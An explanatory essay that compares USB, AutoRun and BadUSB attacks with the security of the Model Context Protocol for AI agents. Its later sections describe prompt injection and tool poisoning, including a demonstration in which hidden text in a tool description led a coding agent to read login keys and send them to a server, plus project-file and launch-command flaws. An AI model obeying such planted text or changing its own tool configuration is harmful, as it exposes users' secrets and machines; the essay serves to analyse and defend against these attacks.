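# What attacks through USB and Thunderbolt devices teach about standard tool interfaces for AI agents

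## How computers attach devices and agents attach tools

Plug-and-play means building computers so that a device from any maker works as soon as someone connects it, without anyone setting switches or installing software by hand. The Universal Serial Bus (USB), which a group of computer companies introduced in 1996, made this common for keyboards, drives and printers. Its designers had the computer do work that a person used to do, mainly identifying the new device and choosing the software to run it. Attackers learned to exploit this automation, along with features that went further by starting a program from an inserted disc or opening the computer's memory to any device connected by cable.

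AI agents now attach tools in much the same way. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps toward a goal and carries them out. It needs tools to affect anything beyond its own text, such as a function that searches a database or one that sends an email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, lets any developer's tool work in any agent application that supports the standard. Device makers have about three decades of experience with attacks and repairs, compared with about two years for MCP. How much of the device makers' experience applies to agents depends on how closely attaching a tool resembles attaching a device.

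### Plugging in a device

A peripheral is a device that attaches to a computer from outside its processor and memory, and the computer is the peripheral's host. When someone plugs a keyboard into a laptop, the port detects a voltage change on the data wires, and the host resets the keyboard so that it responds at a default address. The host then assigns the keyboard its own address and requests its descriptors, short blocks of data that the manufacturer stored in the keyboard.

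The descriptors consist mostly of numbers in fixed positions. Two of these numbers identify the vendor and the product, and another gives the device class, a standard category such as keyboard or storage. The operating system looks the numbers up in its table of drivers, the programs that operate particular kinds of hardware. If it has a driver for that exact vendor and product, it loads that one. Otherwise it usually loads a generic driver for the class, which is why a keyboard works even if its maker was founded after the operating system was released.

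The exchange takes about a second and, on most desktop computers, does not require the user's approval. The host cannot independently check the descriptors, so a device can declare a class it does not belong to. For discs and some drives, older versions of Windows also had a feature called AutoRun, which started whatever program the media specified.

### Messages and shared memory

Once a driver is running, the peripheral and the host exchange data through one of two kinds of interface. *Thunderclap*, Watson's (2025) lecture on a study of malicious peripherals that he and his colleagues published in 2019, contrasts USB, a packet-based protocol, with PCI Express, a memory-based one. PCI Express connects graphics cards, network cards and fast drives to the processor inside the case.

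A USB keyboard does not access the laptop's memory directly. The host polls it at regular intervals, the keyboard answers with a small packet, and the host's controller places that packet in a buffer that the driver set aside. The keyboard controls only the packet's contents, but an attacker who controls the keyboard can still send malformed packets to try to trigger a bug in the driver. Watson likens this to the internet with less scrutiny, and the defences he lists also come from there: firewalls, filtering, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of malformed input to find its bugs.

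For speed, a PCI Express network card instead uses direct memory access (DMA). The driver gives the card a list of memory addresses, and when data arrives from the network, the card writes it to those addresses without going through the processor. The card itself supplies the address in each request, so a malicious card can supply addresses that aren't on the list. Unless an IOMMU, hardware that checks those addresses, blocks the requests, the card can read anything in memory, including files and passwords, and insert its own code.

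While PCI Express stayed inside the case, an attacker generally had to open the machine to exploit this. FireWire, an external connection from the 1990s, had already given outside devices access to memory, and its successor Thunderbolt carries PCI Express over a cable. The USB-C connector then put both families behind one socket. It carries USB packets, Thunderbolt, video and power, so that, in Watson's words, "we can't tell protocol from the connector". People often borrow chargers, docks and display adapters, and the shape of the plug no longer shows whether a device can only send messages or can also read memory.

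### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP also has hosts. An agent host is the application that runs the agent and connects it to tools, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. A client is a component of the agent host that manages one connection to a server. In the architecture overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second for a server that handles local files.

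Those two servers also illustrate the two usual ways of connecting. The file server is local. The agent host starts it as a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output. Sentry's server is remote. It runs on Sentry's computers, receives each message as an ordinary web (HTTP) request, and typically serves many clients at once. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports states that the messages mean the same thing in both cases. The security risks differ greatly, however, because attaching a local server means running somebody else's program on the user's machine.

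The Model Context Protocol resembles USB more than PCI Express, because a server receives requests and sends replies but cannot access the agent host's memory through the protocol. The protocol's maintainers also list as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host should keep the full history and pass on only what each server needs. The message format cannot enforce this principle, so builders of agent hosts have to implement it.

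Servers can offer data, prompt templates and tools, but tools matter most here because the model selects them. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on its reading of the situation. The chapter recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

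### A weather tool from attachment to answer

The same chapter gives a harmless example, a tool that looks up the weather. The user first adds the weather server to the agent host's settings. The host's client then sends the server a tools/list request to get its catalogue of tools.

The reply describes one tool, named get_weather, with the display title "Weather Information Provider". Its tool description, from which the model learns what the tool does and when to use it, is "Get current weather information for a location". Its input schema is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The schema lists one required argument, a piece of text called location, with the note "City name or zip code".

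Next, the agent host combines the catalogues of all its servers into one registry and makes it available to the model, usually by copying the names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context, the text the model uses to decide what to do next. The Model Context Protocol overview leaves the handling of context to each application, and suggests that hosts with many servers load definitions progressively. If a host loads everything at the start, the weather server's text is in the context before the user types a question, and it stays there even if nobody asks about the weather.

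Names can collide in the registry, since two servers may each offer a tool called "search". USB avoids the equivalent problem because an industry body, the USB Implementers Forum, assigns vendor numbers. The Model Context Protocol specification does not guarantee that tool names, or even server names, are unique across servers, so it recommends that agent hosts add their own prefixes to tool names.

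Now the user asks whether to take a coat in New York. The model can only produce output and cannot contact the server, so it writes a structured request that names get_weather and gives "New York" as the location. The agent host intercepts this request, may show it to the user, and has the client send it to the server as a tools/call message. The server gets the weather by whatever means its author chose and returns a line of text giving it as 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that line to the context, which now contains both the question and the result, and the model replies that the user doesn't need a coat.

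Error messages reach the model the same way. If a travel tool receives a departure date in the past, it returns a sentence explaining that the date must be in the future. The specification recommends that the client pass this sentence on so that the model can correct the date and retry.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

The sequence above follows the MCP version that took effect on July 28, 2026. That version is still current, since the maintainers' November update to the MCP roadmap schedules the next release for March 30, 2027.

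Under the preceding version, of November 2025, a client had to complete a handshake with the server before requesting the catalogue. The handshake settled the protocol version and the features each side supported. A remote server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. The Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate explains that this tied the client to whichever copy of the server had issued the ID, which was awkward for a service that runs on many machines.

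The final Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes confirms that the protocol no longer has a handshake or a session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. A client can send an optional server/discover request to learn a server's features in advance, and every server must support this request. To keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, a server returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call.

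Servers can also no longer send requests of their own. If a server needs more information halfway through a call, it replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. This makes MCP more like USB, where the host schedules the transfers. But MCP is less like USB now that it has dropped the handshake. A USB device is attached from the time the host reads its descriptors until someone unplugs it. A remote MCP server is now attached only in the sense that it has an entry in the agent host's settings and the host fetched its catalogue at some earlier time.

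The other main change concerns how old that catalogue may be. Replies to tools/list must now include a period for which the client may treat them as fresh (five minutes in the weather example) and a marker for whether different users may share the stored copy. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the final text, describes the period as a hint and explicitly not a guarantee. The server may change its tools before the time runs out, and a client may go on using an expired list if it cannot fetch a new one. This is weaker than the maintainers' release-candidate post in May, which said that clients would "know exactly" how long a list is fresh. A client can also subscribe to notices of changes, but delivery is best-effort. These rules deal only with freshness and do not require an agent host to compare a new description with the old one.

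The redesign was a response to growth. In December 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025), a review of the protocol's first year, reported 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. By the July release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement put monthly downloads at close to half a billion. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a more cautious figure of over 400 million and reports more than 950 servers in the directory for its Claude models. Download counts include automated builds, so they are a poor guide to how many people use the protocol. Tool calls are a better measure of use, and according to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their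 January level by August.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated the MCP standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which also looks after much widely used open-source software. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) launched with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block.

### The USB-C comparison and its limit

The comparison between tools and devices comes from promoters of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's introduction says, "Think of MCP like a USB-C port for AI applications," and Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* also describes it as USB-C for language models. The comparison is fair as a description of the economics. Ten applications and a hundred tools would need a thousand custom connections if every pair required its own. With a common standard, each application and each tool implements the protocol once,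 for a total of 110 implementations.

The comparison also holds in a way its promoters probably did not intend. A USB-C socket looks the same whether a peripheral sends messages or accesses the computer's memory directly, and an MCP catalogue looks the same whether the server is a remote web service or a program running on the user's own laptop.

Devices and tools differ in how the host learns what it has attached. A driver reads fixed fields. The number for "keyboard", for example, sits in a known position and has one meaning. A USB device can also supply text, such as a product name, but the operating system generally just displays it. The schema in an MCP tool definition is somewhat like those fixed fields, since software can check that a location argument is text. But the tool's description is prose, which the model interprets along with everything else in its context to decide what to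 do.

Malformed packets can exploit drivers even when the fields are fixed, but these attacks rely on bugs that the drivers' makers can fix. A model that acts on a sentence in its context is doing what its developers built it to do. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The weather server could return the temperature followed by a sentence directing the model to do something the user never requested. The server's author could also put such a sentence in the tool's description, which enters the model's context before any call. Agent hosts label which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the two different weight, but the model still has to determine whether each sentence is an instruction.

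A host also cannot solve the problem by having the model ignore what servers write, because the Model Context Protocol specification relies on the model using it. The specification has servers explain errors in words so that the model will change its next call, and it advises authors to state in a tool's description how long a stored basket will last, so that the model can consider this before creating one.

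## Code that runs on attachment: AutoRun and tool launch commands

Prompt injection can only happen once a model reads an attacker's text. A local MCP server creates a risk earlier, because the agent host has to start the server's program to get its tool descriptions. A malicious program is already running by the time the model receives them. Windows users faced a similar problem with AutoRun for more than a decade.

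### How Windows read autorun.inf

In Windows, AutoRun started a program when someone inserted a disc or other media. A related feature, AutoPlay, showed a menu of actions, such as playing a music CD or copying its tracks. Microsoft noted in April 2009 that AutoPlay also read the file AutoRun depended on, and that many companies used this to launch their installers.

That file was autorun.inf, a short text file that the disc's maker put on the disc. Microsoft's *Autorun.inf Entries*, a reference page for developers, lists what the file could contain. An "open" entry gave the path of a program to start. A "shellexecute" entry could name a program or a document, and Windows would open a document in the application that normally handled its type. Other entries set the drive's icon and label, and the text of an item in the AutoPlay menu.

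When a user inserted a software CD on Windows XP, Windows read the open entry in the disc's autorun.inf file and started the program specified there. Windows Vista read the same entry but displayed the AutoPlay menu, with the program as one of the choices, and waited for the user to click.

Starting with Windows XP Service Pack 2, an autorun.inf file on an ordinary USB stick could add a program from the stick to the AutoPlay menu if it also supplied the text for the menu item. Windows always listed this item first and preselected it, so a user who accepted the default ran the program. Microsoft advised developers to choose text and an icon that identified the program and the company behind it, but Windows could not check whether they had.

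An autorun.inf file could also make a program run when the user double-clicked the drive's icon to look at the files. *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly*, a January 2009 alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, lists this route alongside the menu and warns that connecting a device could run code with no further action by the user. That warning applies most clearly to discs, since Microsoft's reference page describes a menu for ordinary USB sticks.

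### Conficker's menu item

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in 2008 and infected roughly 7 million computers at its height, according to Kandek (2012), in *Microsoft SIR 2012*. Zdrnja (2009), in *Conficker's autorun and social engineering*, attributed part of this success to the worm's several ways of spreading. It exploited a flaw in Windows, guessed administrators' passwords on local networks, and copied itself and an autorun.inf file to removable drives and shared network folders.

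Most of that file was random data, about 60 kilobytes of it, which led some antivirus programs to skip a proper scan of the drive. Three working entries were mixed in with the random data. One named the worm as the program to start, another set the text of the menu item to "Open folder to view files", and the third took the standard folder icon from one of Windows' own files.

When someone plugged an infected USB stick into a Vista computer with default settings, the AutoPlay menu showed two options that both appeared to open the folder, but the upper one ran Conficker. The only clue was the heading above it, "Install or run program", which Windows added because it found a shellexecute entry in the stick's autorun.inf file.

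Vista required the user's approval before running a program from an attached drive, which should have been an improvement on XP. But its designers let a file on the drive describe the choice, so when the user agreed to open a folder, Windows ran the program.

Virus Bulletin (2009), a magazine for malware researchers, tried an early version of Windows 7 that February and found the same behaviour as in Vista. It did not expect users to become careful enough to avoid launching malware from a menu, and proposed ending AutoRun for programs on any writable media. A worm can copy itself onto a USB stick but not onto a finished software CD.

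### The repairs of 2009 to 2011

Microsoft's instructions for turning off AutoRun did not fully work. One setting was supposed to disable AutoPlay on every type of drive, but US-CERT found that Windows could still run a drive's program when the user clicked the drive's icon. A second setting did not stop newly connected devices from starting programs. US-CERT recommended making Windows ignore autorun.inf files, which blocked every way of launching programs that depended on those files.

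On February 24, 2009, Microsoft issued an update that fixed its setting for disabling AutoRun, and US-CERT found in tests that the corrected setting was as effective as the workaround. However, the update did not turn AutoRun off, so it only helped people who had already changed the setting or knew to change it.

Microsoft changed the default in Windows 7. On April 28, 2009, it announced that AutoPlay would no longer offer to run programs named by autorun.inf on removable media, except for optical discs. It also reworded the menu for discs to make clear that the program would run from external media. This was close to what Virus Bulletin had proposed two months earlier.

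XP and Vista users waited longer, as the dated list of updates in Microsoft's security advisory shows (Microsoft, 2009). In August 2009 the company released the Windows 7 behaviour for these older systems, but only as a download that users had to find themselves. It moved the update to the automatic service on February 8, 2011. A week later, in *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* on the blog of the antivirus company F-Secure, Sean (2011) pointed out that his XP test machine listed the update as optional, so Windows would not install it automatically. On February 22 Microsoft changed the delivery so that most users would not need to do anything.

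After the update, users could still run a program from a USB stick, but they had to open the folder, find the program and double-click it. Microsoft had separated connecting a drive from deciding to run something on it, which AutoRun had combined.

Microsoft did not consider this change a vulnerability fix. In *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, Shostack (2011) explained that Microsoft used "vulnerability" for accidental functionality that lets someone violate a system's security, whereas AutoRun worked "by design" and had legitimate uses. Microsoft therefore labelled the update "Important, non-security" and offered a tool for customers who wanted to restore the old behaviour. Microsoft could thus change a harmful default without first agreeing that it was a flaw, a distinction that matters in the later dispute over MCP.

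### What the infection figures measure

Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reported that by May 2011, infections per scanned computer were 59% lower on XP and 74% lower on Vista than in 2010. The data came from the Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free Microsoft program that finds and deletes common malware.

Other figures from the same period use different baselines. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* counts from January 2011, the month before the automatic update, and reports a 62% fall for the one version of XP that Microsoft still supported. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* compares the three months after the update with the three months before it and finds 1.3 million fewer infections on XP and Vista. It also reports that infections fell from a peak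 of about 1.8 million in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011. That peak came eight months before the automatic update, so some of the decline may have happened before the update.

These numbers count infections by malware that can spread through AutoRun, whether or not AutoRun caused the infection. Much of this malware had other ways to spread. A computer infected with Conficker, for example, might have caught the worm over the network. Shostack wrote that good data on successful AutoRun attacks were probably impossible to get.

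Other things could also have lowered the figures. Owners kept installing the fix for the flaw that Conficker exploited, and the removal tool deleted malware from the computers it scanned, which left fewer computers that could infect a stick. But the fall was steep and began almost as soon as the update went out, which gradual cleaning alone doesn't easily explain. The update was probably the main cause of the sudden drop, though the 59% and 74% can't be attributed entirely to it.

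AutoRun malware persisted after the update. Microsoft attributed more than a third of malware spread in the first half of 2011 to AutoRun abuse, though that period includes several weeks before the update. According to Kandek, Conficker was still active in the second half of 2011.

### USB sticks that presented themselves as CD drives

Microsoft left AutoRun working for CDs and DVDs. Shostack said Microsoft accepted the risk because it had not seen malware spread this way in the wild and because people burn discs less often than they plug in USB drives.

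The exception for discs also covered some USB sticks, whose firmware (software built into the device) makes them appear to the computer as CD drives. Microsoft acknowledged this when it announced the Windows 7 change, explaining that Windows would treat such a stick as a CD because the hardware determines the drive's type. The 2011 update did not affect these sticks either.

Companies had ordinary commercial reasons for building these devices. U3 was a format for USB sticks that carried their own software and could start it on any Windows computer. Datamation's *Securing Windows Autorun Autoplay good method vs bad method* gives another example, a 2008 LG phone that appeared as a CD drive when plugged in so that its owner could easily sync music with a computer. According to Shostack, companies that needed AutoRun built U3 functionality into their devices after Microsoft announced the restriction.

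Shostack's argument about burning discs does not cover a USB stick that passes for a CD drive, which is as easy to carry and lend as any other stick. Such a stick requires special firmware, so a worm like Conficker could not make one out of every ordinary stick just by copying a file, and the update still removed the easiest way to spread. But an attacker who prepared a stick in advance could still get the old behaviour, because the rule depended on the drive type that the device itself reported.

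### How an agent host starts a local tool

To attach a local MCP server, a user adds an entry to the agent host's settings. The entry names a program and its arguments, which is roughly what an `open` entry in `autorun.inf` contained. The host starts the program and requests a list of its tools over standard input and output (stdio).

The host can't determine from the entry whether the program is an MCP server, so it has to start the program and wait for a valid reply. If the entry names a calculator, the calculator opens before the host detects that there is no server. A harmful program could finish its work in that time.

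In the simplest case, the user wrote the entry and knows what it does. The entry is more like AutoRun when it comes from somebody else. Some agent hosts offer one-click installation, where a link on a web page supplies the entry. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, warned that some hosts ran the supplied command without showing it. The proposal, now final in the MCP standards process, requires a host with one-click installation to display the exact command in full and run it only if the user approves.

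The MCP rule avoids the mistake in Vista's menu, where Conficker's file could describe the program as a folder, by having the host show the command itself. It still relies on the user to understand a line of code. Delimarsky notes that users may still approve malicious commands and that attackers may write commands that look legitimate. The rule covers installation through a link, but entries can reach a host in other ways.

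### Project files in Claude Code

Developers run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from a command line inside a project folder. Teams usually keep that folder in a shared repository, and Claude Code can read settings from it so that everyone on the team has the same configuration. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, examines what happens when the repository comes from an attacker. It describes three flaws, published in February 2026 after Anthropic had fixed them.

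The first involved hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, for example to format a file after each edit. A project's settings could include a hook that ran as soon as a session began, and the researchers set one to open the calculator. When they started Claude Code, they had to confirm in a dialog that they trusted the folder. The dialog mentioned that files might run with their permission. They agreed, expecting a second prompt before any command ran, but the calculator opened at once. Check Point reported this in July 2025, and by late August Anthropic had added a more explicit warning.

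Next, Donenfeld and Vanunu looked at MCP servers. A project can include a file that lists the servers it uses, each with its launch command, and Claude Code starts them when a conversation opens. The new warning covered these commands, so they looked for a way around it and found that Claude Code had settings to approve a project's servers automatically, which the project could also supply. With these settings in place, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before anyone could answer it. Anthropic fixed this within three weeks of the report, in September 2025, by ensuring that no MCP server starts before the user approves, whatever the project's files contain.

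The third flaw exposed the user's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying account, rather than starting a program. A project could change the web address where Claude Code sent its requests to the model, and each request carried the key. Claude Code sent the first requests before the user had answered the trust dialog, so an attacker's server could collect the key. The attacker could then also use it to reach teammates' files in a shared workspace. Anthropic fixed the flaw in December 2025 by delaying all such requests until the user has confirmed the dialog.

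The researchers used harmless tests and reported no attacks on real users, but their findings show that a project file can closely resemble autorun.inf. Developers download a repository to look at its code, just as people plugged in a USB stick to see its files, and in both cases one of the files could start a program.

The second and third repairs are stronger than the first because programs and requests now wait for the user's answer. The first mainly improved the wording of the question, so it protects only users who read and understand the dialog. Anthropic told Check Point that it was developing further controls.

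### The dispute over OX Security's findings

In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* made the much broader claim that the way MCP launches local servers is a critical vulnerability in the protocol itself. Anthropic's software development kits contain a function that runs a given command to start a server. The kits don't check whether the command is safe, and the command runs even if it doesn't start a valid server. OX argues that every developer who builds on the kits inherits this danger.

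OX sells products that detect the problem, so its estimates of the scale need some care. The figure of over 150 million counts downloads, not installations, and the 200,000 is an upper estimate of vulnerable instances. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, the company confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet. OX also ran commands on six live services, which is better evidence of real danger than either of the larger numbers.

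The vulnerable products all let someone other than the machine's owner influence the launch command. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several web applications with a page for adding MCP servers. Anyone who could reach the page, in some cases without logging in, could make the computer hosting the application run a program of their choice. In other products, the page offered only remote servers, but the software behind it still accepted requests to launch local ones. The early AutoRun settings had the same flaw, since they blocked one way to launch a program but left another open.

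OX reported the problem to Anthropic in January 2026 and recommended changes to the kits, which Anthropic declined to make. According to OX, as quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that launching a program is an explicit part of how local servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". OX adds that Anthropic considers input checking the developer's responsibility. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that this fuller account of Anthropic's position comes from OX, and that Anthropic published no statement of its own and did not answer VentureBeat's questions.

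Other developers took the same position. LangChain, which makes a popular library for building agents, replied that an application's author has to check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP's developers, who make a library for MCP servers, did not consider the behavior a vulnerability because the specification calls for the host to start a program. Some companies answered that the command ran inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could not reach other users' data. OX accepted that but pointed out that an attacker could still use the computing power, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

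The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain this position in their security policy by saying that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Checking the messages between host and server can't take that ability away, and the maintainers warn that the stdio connection is not a sandbox.

Anthropic has a good case. Most programming languages have a function that starts another program, and few people would call the language vulnerable because a website's developer connected that function to a public form. The application that received the command can determine whether it came from the machine's owner or a stranger, but the kit can't, because it receives only the text. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server in response to the disclosure, also judged OX's technical finding narrower than its headline, because the danger arises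 where untrusted input reaches the launch command.

OX's own evidence also weakens one of its proposed remedies, which is for the kits to accept only commands on an allowlist. The products Upsonic and Flowise already had such lists, and OX got past both because some of the permitted programs can be made to run other commands. VentureBeat considers this Anthropic's strongest technical argument, that filtering would either break the connection or move the problem one layer down. A list of complete commands, with fixed arguments, would be harder to get around. OX recommends something like this to application developers, who can let users choose from prepared commands. That would suit a public website well, but it would be less useful on a programmer's laptop, where the point of MCP is to attach tools that nobody prepared for.

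OX is more persuasive about the pattern of mistakes. It made over 30 disclosures and obtained at least ten entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and other researchers had separately reported similar flaws in at least five more products. When this many developers misuse a function the same way, its design or documentation is probably part of the cause. Some developers have since fixed their products, including LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, while Upsonic added only a warning. Patching individual products doesn't stop the next developer from making the same mistake. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, describing the protocol's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

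Anthropic seems right that the application that accepts a command is responsible for checking it, but this doesn't settle whether the kits should stay as they are. Microsoft also insisted that AutoRun worked as designed, and it still withdrew the feature from USB sticks because it was harming too many people. Microsoft's choice was easier, though, because a USB stick without AutoRun still stores files, whereas a local MCP server provides no tools if the host refuses to start it.

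### When starting a program is the purpose

People usually conclude from AutoRun that a computer should never start code just because someone attached something. Whether this applies to a local tool depends on what the user was trying to do.

Someone who opens a project folder or asks an agent to summarise a web page has asked to see content and has not asked to run a new program. An agent host can therefore refuse to start one without denying the user anything they wanted. The AutoRun lesson applies fully here. A file that arrives with a project may propose a server, but it should not be able to start or approve it. Anthropic's second repair put this rule into Claude Code.

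Installing a local tool is different, because the user has asked for a program to run. A keyboard can use a generic driver already in the operating system, but a local MCP server brings its own code, so attaching one is much more like installing an application. The host can make sure that the user chose this program and saw the real command, but then it has to run the code. A rule about starting programs cannot determine whether the code is trustworthy or how much of the machine it can reach. Users can avoid launching the code on their own machine by choosing a remote server, but then they have to send their data to someone else's computer.

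With AutoRun, Windows waited for a person to click, but an agent can edit files itself, possibly including the one that lists its own servers. OX found that in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, text on a malicious web page could lead the agent to add a server to that list, and the editor then started the server without asking the user. OX reported that Claude Code, Cursor and several other coding tools required at least one approval before such an edit, though the user might not know what the edit contained. The tools' developers did not consider this a vulnerability, since the user had allowed the change. But if the user believes the approval is for an ordinary edit, it offers no more protection than the click that launched Conficker. To keep the separation that Microsoft eventually made between connecting a drive and running its program, an agent host has to treat a change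 to its server list as a request to install software, even when its own agent makes the change.

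## Devices and tools that describe themselves

Hosts rely on USB devices and MCP servers to describe themselves. The USB sticks that posed as CD drives to keep AutoRun working exploited this, but a false description can do much more than start a program from a disc.

### What a device class fixes

Before USB, someone who bought a scanner or joystick usually had to install its maker's driver. The USB Implementers Forum removed much of this work by publishing a specification for each common class of device. Each specification defines the commands a host may send and the format of the device's replies. In the simplest keyboard format, each report is eight bytes long. One byte shows which modifier keys, such as Shift, are held down, one is reserved, and the other six list ordinary keys. A driver written for this format works with any keyboard that follows it. Storage has its own class, whose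 driver reads and writes numbered blocks of data.

One device can declare several classes. A headset may be an audio device and, for its volume buttons, a human interface device, the class that covers keyboards and mice. The fact that a new device declares both storage and a keyboard therefore does not by itself make it suspicious. A maker whose product fits no class can declare it vendor-specific and supply a driver.

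The class number comes from the device's firmware, which also controls everything the device does afterwards. The basic USB exchange includes no signature and no inspection of the hardware. Some false declarations fail, since a device that declares itself storage but ignores storage commands won't work. But a device that declares itself a keyboard and sends properly formatted keystrokes is a keyboard as far as the operating system can tell. It deceives the person who plugged it in thinking it was a memory stick.

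### BadUSB and the industry's reply

In August 2014, Karsten Nohl, Sascha Krißler and Jakob Lell of SRLabs, a security research company in Berlin, presented BadUSB at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. The attack makes an ordinary memory stick identify itself as another kind of device. Every stick contains a controller chip that runs firmware. The team reverse-engineered the firmware of one widely sold controller and replaced it over USB, without opening the stick. The altered stick identified itself as a keyboard and typed commands, which the computer ran with the permissions of the logged-in user. In another demonstration, a device identified itself as a network adapter and redirected the computer's internet traffic.

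Gadgets that imitated keyboards were already on sale, but SRLabs showed that software could turn a stick somebody already owned into one. An infected computer could therefore, in principle, alter every suitable stick plugged into it. Antivirus programs were little help because they scan stored files, and the firmware controls what the host sees of the storage. Reformatting the stick leaves the firmware in place. Nohl reported later in 2014 that only about half of the controller chips his group examined could be reprogrammed, though a buyer had no practical way to tell which chip a stick contained.

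The USB Implementers Forum did not announce a change to the standard. In a statement to Wired, it advised consumers to use devices from trusted sources and to let only trusted sources interact with them. This advice makes sense for a stick found in a car park but doesn't help much with a colleague's, since the colleague may be trustworthy and still not know that a computer has altered it. The forum told the BBC that the USB specifications allowed for additional security, that manufacturers decided whether to include it, and that more security would probably raise prices.

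Criminals have since used the keyboard trick. In March 2020 the security company Trustwave described a USB stick that a US hospitality business had received by post, with a letter offering a Best Buy gift card. The stick acted as a keyboard and typed commands that downloaded malware. The FBI attributed these mailings to FIN7, a criminal group known for stealing payment card data. In January 2022 the FBI warned of further packages, sent since August 2021, that posed as Amazon gifts or as COVID-19 guidance from the US health department. These cases confirm that false declarations work on real victims, but they are not evidence that firmware infections spread from stick to stick, because the devices were built to act as keyboards from the start.

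### Tool descriptions that give orders

An MCP server describes itself through the names, descriptions and parameter notes of its tools. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions to the model in this text. The company sells security products for agents.

The company demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Its test server offered a working tool for adding two numbers. The model received the tool's whole description, which included a passage addressed to it. That passage led the agent to read private files on the user's machine, including login keys, and pass their contents to the server in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but did not display the full argument, so the user saw only a simple request to add two numbers.

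A remote server can carry out tool poisoning without running a malicious program on the user's machine. It only has to return text, because the agent does the harmful work with access it already has. Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change its description after the user approves it, and that one tool's text can change how the agent uses another tool.

The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the report, blamed a general weakness of language models, which "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". That was a fair summary in April 2025. Some newer models must still read these instructions but refuse to follow most of them, as the measurements below show.

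The MCP specification addresses part of the problem. Besides its description, a tool can have annotations, which are optional fields that classify its behaviour, for example as read-only or destructive. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client can comply by ignoring the annotations when it decides whether a call is safe. It can't ignore the descriptions, because the model needs them to use the tools.

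### How many servers carry poisoned descriptions

The most often repeated figure is that 5.5% of servers "exhibit MCP-specific tool poisoning". It comes from the abstract of *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a study of 1,899 open-source servers, but the sample behind the figure was far smaller. The researchers first removed projects with fewer than ten stars, the approval marks that users give on the code-hosting site GitHub, which left 583. Each server had to be installed and configured by hand, so they randomly chose 83 to test with mcp-scan, a scanner made by Invariant Labs, which worked on 73 of them.

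The 5.5% is four servers out of 73, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. The results section is worded more cautiously than the abstract and describes the four as "potential" tool poisoning. An early version of a scanner flagged them, which doesn't show that anyone built them to do harm.

In a much larger search, reported in *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353. A program searched the tool descriptions in that code for patterns such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or to hide an action from the user, and found no matches. From this, Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of servers carry overt poisoning.

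That bound is probably too low. The program recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so in most of them it may have had no description to check. Zero in 4,238 would give an upper bound of about 0.09%. Kraishan measured how accurately the search recognises the study's other categories, but could not do this for poisoned tools because the search found none. Kraishan acknowledges that the search would miss disguised instructions. A remote server could also send clients text that differs from the text in its public code.

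In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) extracted about 31,000 tools from four unofficial registries and found 18 servers with suspicious tool metadata. In five of these, the metadata only told the model to use another tool, apparently because the developers didn't realise that this could cause confusion. For instance, an email tool might mention the tool that marks a message as handled.

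Differences in definition probably explain most of the gap between 5.5% and zero. A scanner that flags any description containing commands will flag many harmless ones, while a search for the wording of published attacks will miss subtler attacks. On this evidence, crude poisoning is rare in public registries, likely affecting fewer than one server in a thousand. Nobody has a good estimate of how common disguised poisoning is. Server counts also leave out how many people use each server, and one poisoned server with many users could do more harm than a hundred with very few.

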